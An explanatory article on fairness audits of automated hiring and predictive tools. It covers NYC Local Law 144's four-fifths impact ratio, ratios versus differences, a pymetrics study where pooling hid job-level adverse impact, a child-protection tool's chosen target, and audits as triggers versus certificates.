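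Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the city's worked examples, Native American women are the only combined group with a ratio below four fifths, at 0.789. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio, although the employer would still have to publish how many of them applied and their selection rate. The exemption is reasonable because selecting one more of the 17 would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

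The law sets no pass mark for these audits, so strictly speaking nobody can pass one. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law does not require employers to take any particular action on the results. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives above-median scores to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer who published that figure would meet the audit requirement, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

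In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right department. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

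*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit. The figure is hard to interpret because employers have discretion over whether they count as covered (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). The law remains in effect, and other legislators are taking different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

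### Ratios and differences

The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of two rates, but an auditor could also use their difference. The two methods can rank the same cases in opposite orders. In the table, each ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher.

| Selection rates of two groups | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
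| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 90% and 98% | 8 points | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The employer in the first row fails the four-fifths test, and the one in the second row passes. But if each had 1,000 applicants from the less selected group, raising that group's selection rate to match the other group's would mean 10 more selections at the first employer and 100 more at the second. The test uses the ratio of the two rates, which measures how much better one group's chances are, rather than the difference between them, which reflects how many people the gap affects.

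Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, work out how the two are related. They measure unfairness on the ratio scale as 1 minus the ratio, which gives

1 − lower rate / higher rate = (higher rate − lower rate) / higher rate

The right-hand side is the difference divided by a number no greater than 1, so it is at least as large as the difference. A limit on the ratio therefore also limits the difference. If two groups pass the four-fifths test, their selection rates are at most 20 percentage points apart. But a 20-point limit on the difference would allow an employer to select 20% of one group and nobody from the other.

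For this reason, Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless an application gives a specific reason to prefer differences. They are especially concerned about rare errors, where one group's risk can be double another's even though the difference is tiny. Few researchers seem to have considered which to use. When the team asked five sets of authors why they had used differences, all five said that earlier papers had done so.

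The last column of the table gives a reason to be cautious about this advice. A ratio changes when an auditor counts rejections instead of selections, while a difference stays the same. In the third row, one group's members are five times as likely to be rejected, but the selection rates still pass a four-fifths test. That might be acceptable for a prize but not for food aid, where a refusal does serious harm. Publishing both rates would let readers make either comparison.

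Neither form removes the effect of chance. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* showed that the rule can often produce large statistical errors, both finding adverse impact where there is none and missing it where it exists. If an employer selects half of all applicants regardless of race, and there are 50 applicants in each of two groups, the ratio will fall below four fifths about a quarter of the time.

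### A hiring tool that looks fair on average

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. A recommendation therefore meant that an applicant played like the current staff, not necessarily that they would do the job well.

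Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and got the same result, then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
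|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

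Pooling can hide a pattern like this. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, said in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Pooling can even hide a disadvantage that a group suffers in every job, as in this invented case.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
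|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 320 of 400 = 80% | 540 of 900 = 60% | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 240 of 600 = 40% | 30 of 100 = 30% | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 560 of 1,000 = 56% | 570 of 1,000 = 57% | 1.00 |

Black applicants are recommended at a lower rate for both jobs, but most of them applied for the warehouse job, which has a higher recommendation rate, and that raises their overall rate.

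Bana said that the warehouse and finance example was "roughly the pattern we found". But the published figures suggest that large reversals were uncommon, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Dilution probably mattered more, because roughly nine in ten positions showed no adverse impact against Black applicants and counted towards the same average.

The city's rules allow this kind of pooling. An auditor may combine data from several employers, and the department says those employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of position. The pymetrics data end before enforcement of Local Law 144 began in July 2023, so the study did not test any audit done under that law, but it shows that the calculation in the city's example can miss adverse impact in particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately.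 However, ratios are unreliable for positions with few applicants, and the team had to leave out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

The study can't show that the tool was unfair to the people it rejected. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models chose, had no record of race for about 60% of applicants, and didn't see whom employers hired. Stanford Report (2026), the university's news service, notes that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased.

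They also found a problem that no comparison of groups would detect. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The company reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so someone whose results scored poorly on most of its models could be turned away by one employer after another.

### When the target is already fixed

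The impact ratio at least uses the decision that applicants care about. Audits of predictive tools often depend on an outcome that someone chose long before the audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe one such tool in their review of audits in the Global South, which they define as Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia.

A Latin American government used a predictive tool to find children whose rights were at risk, based on 280 variables and records of 3.9 million children. Its developers tested five possible targets and chose to predict entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, they chose this target because they could predict it most accurately, not because it was closest to a violation of children's rights. Many abused children never enter such a programme, sometimes because it has no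 room or because the agency never hears of them. The tool therefore directed caseworkers towards children who resembled earlier cases. An auditor who compared groups' error rates against this target would count the tool as correct when it failed to flag a neglected child unknown to the agency.

The headline figure was also easy to misread. The tool had an AUC of 0.94, but it flagged only 73% of the children who were separated. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated, and the tool suggested alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. At those rates, it would suggest 500 alerts per 10,000 children, catching about 22 of the 30 who were separated and missing 8. The AUC doesn't measure performance at the threshold in use, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out. But it also doesn't depend on the base rate, so they aren't quite right that the rarity of separation inflates it.

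Outsiders can't check their findings, because the commissioning institutions never released the audit, which dates from 2019 and 2020, and the review doesn't name the country. Both authors also write for Eticas, which carries out audits, and they want funders to require more audits. Still, they count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across these regions in a decade, compared with 234 documented public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

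Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that a system can pass an audit without anyone having examined its objective. An institution chooses the objective, which is partly a political decision. Engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors check whether the system meets that target consistently across groups. The public then hears that the system has passed an audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering" and stress that it doesn't require anyone to conceal discrimination. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

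Their main example is the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. It only partly supports them, since Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the flaw after the designers had chosen what to predict. But an auditor without independent health records couldn't have exposed it. An auditor hired by a welfare agency can report that the agency's policy is punitive, but elected officials have a better claim to decide whether to change it.

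The European Union's AI Act covers some of these matters. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, it requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including by identifying the affected groups, assessing the risks and arranging redress. The Act encourages them to involve those groups only "where appropriate". Hiring tools are on its high-risk list, but the EU has postponed the relevant requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026.

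### Triggers and certificates

The impact ratio's simplicity is also its main advantage. An auditor needs to know only who applied, who went forward and each person's group. Nobody has to agree on who was qualified or how bad a wrongful rejection is, and an employer can't avoid the calculation by arguing that the rejected applicants were weak. Errors in outcome labels can't distort the ratio, and anyone with the published counts can repeat the calculation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise Local Law 144 for measuring what is easy to measure, but they are just as critical of frameworks that invoke fairness without defining any test.

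These advantages matter most when people use the metric as a trigger, where a bad result obliges somebody to investigate but a good result leaves open whether the tool is fair. When people use it as a certificate, a good result ends the inquiry. A metric can work well as a trigger and badly as a certificate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 hiring tools unjustifiably disadvantage some group in a particular job, and that a pooled audit finds a low ratio for 60 of those 200 and for 40 of the other 800.

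- If a tool has a low ratio, the chance that it is one of the bad ones rises from 20% to 60% (60 of 100).
- If it has a good ratio, the chance falls only from 20% to about 16% (140 of 900).

A low ratio is a strong reason to look further, but a good one should hardly change what anyone believes. If the audit serves as a certificate, missing a problem does more harm than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm only makes an employer defend its procedure, while a certificate discourages anyone else from looking.

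Under the 1978 guidelines, a low ratio triggers a requirement that the employer justify the procedure. A good overall ratio is closer to a certificate, because the agencies will then usually leave the employer alone. Under Local Law 144, a low ratio triggers nothing by itself, but the published report can easily serve as a certificate. Dunham describes companies that ask a vendor whether its tool has been audited, receive a report that it passed, and move on. The city could make the audit a better trigger by requiring ratios for each position and a written explanation of any ratio below four fifths.

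A trigger also works only if someone responds to it. New York City's consumer department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A 2025 federal executive order put under scrutiny the legal theory that employers can be liable for adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues consider the order's effect on future employment policy unclear.
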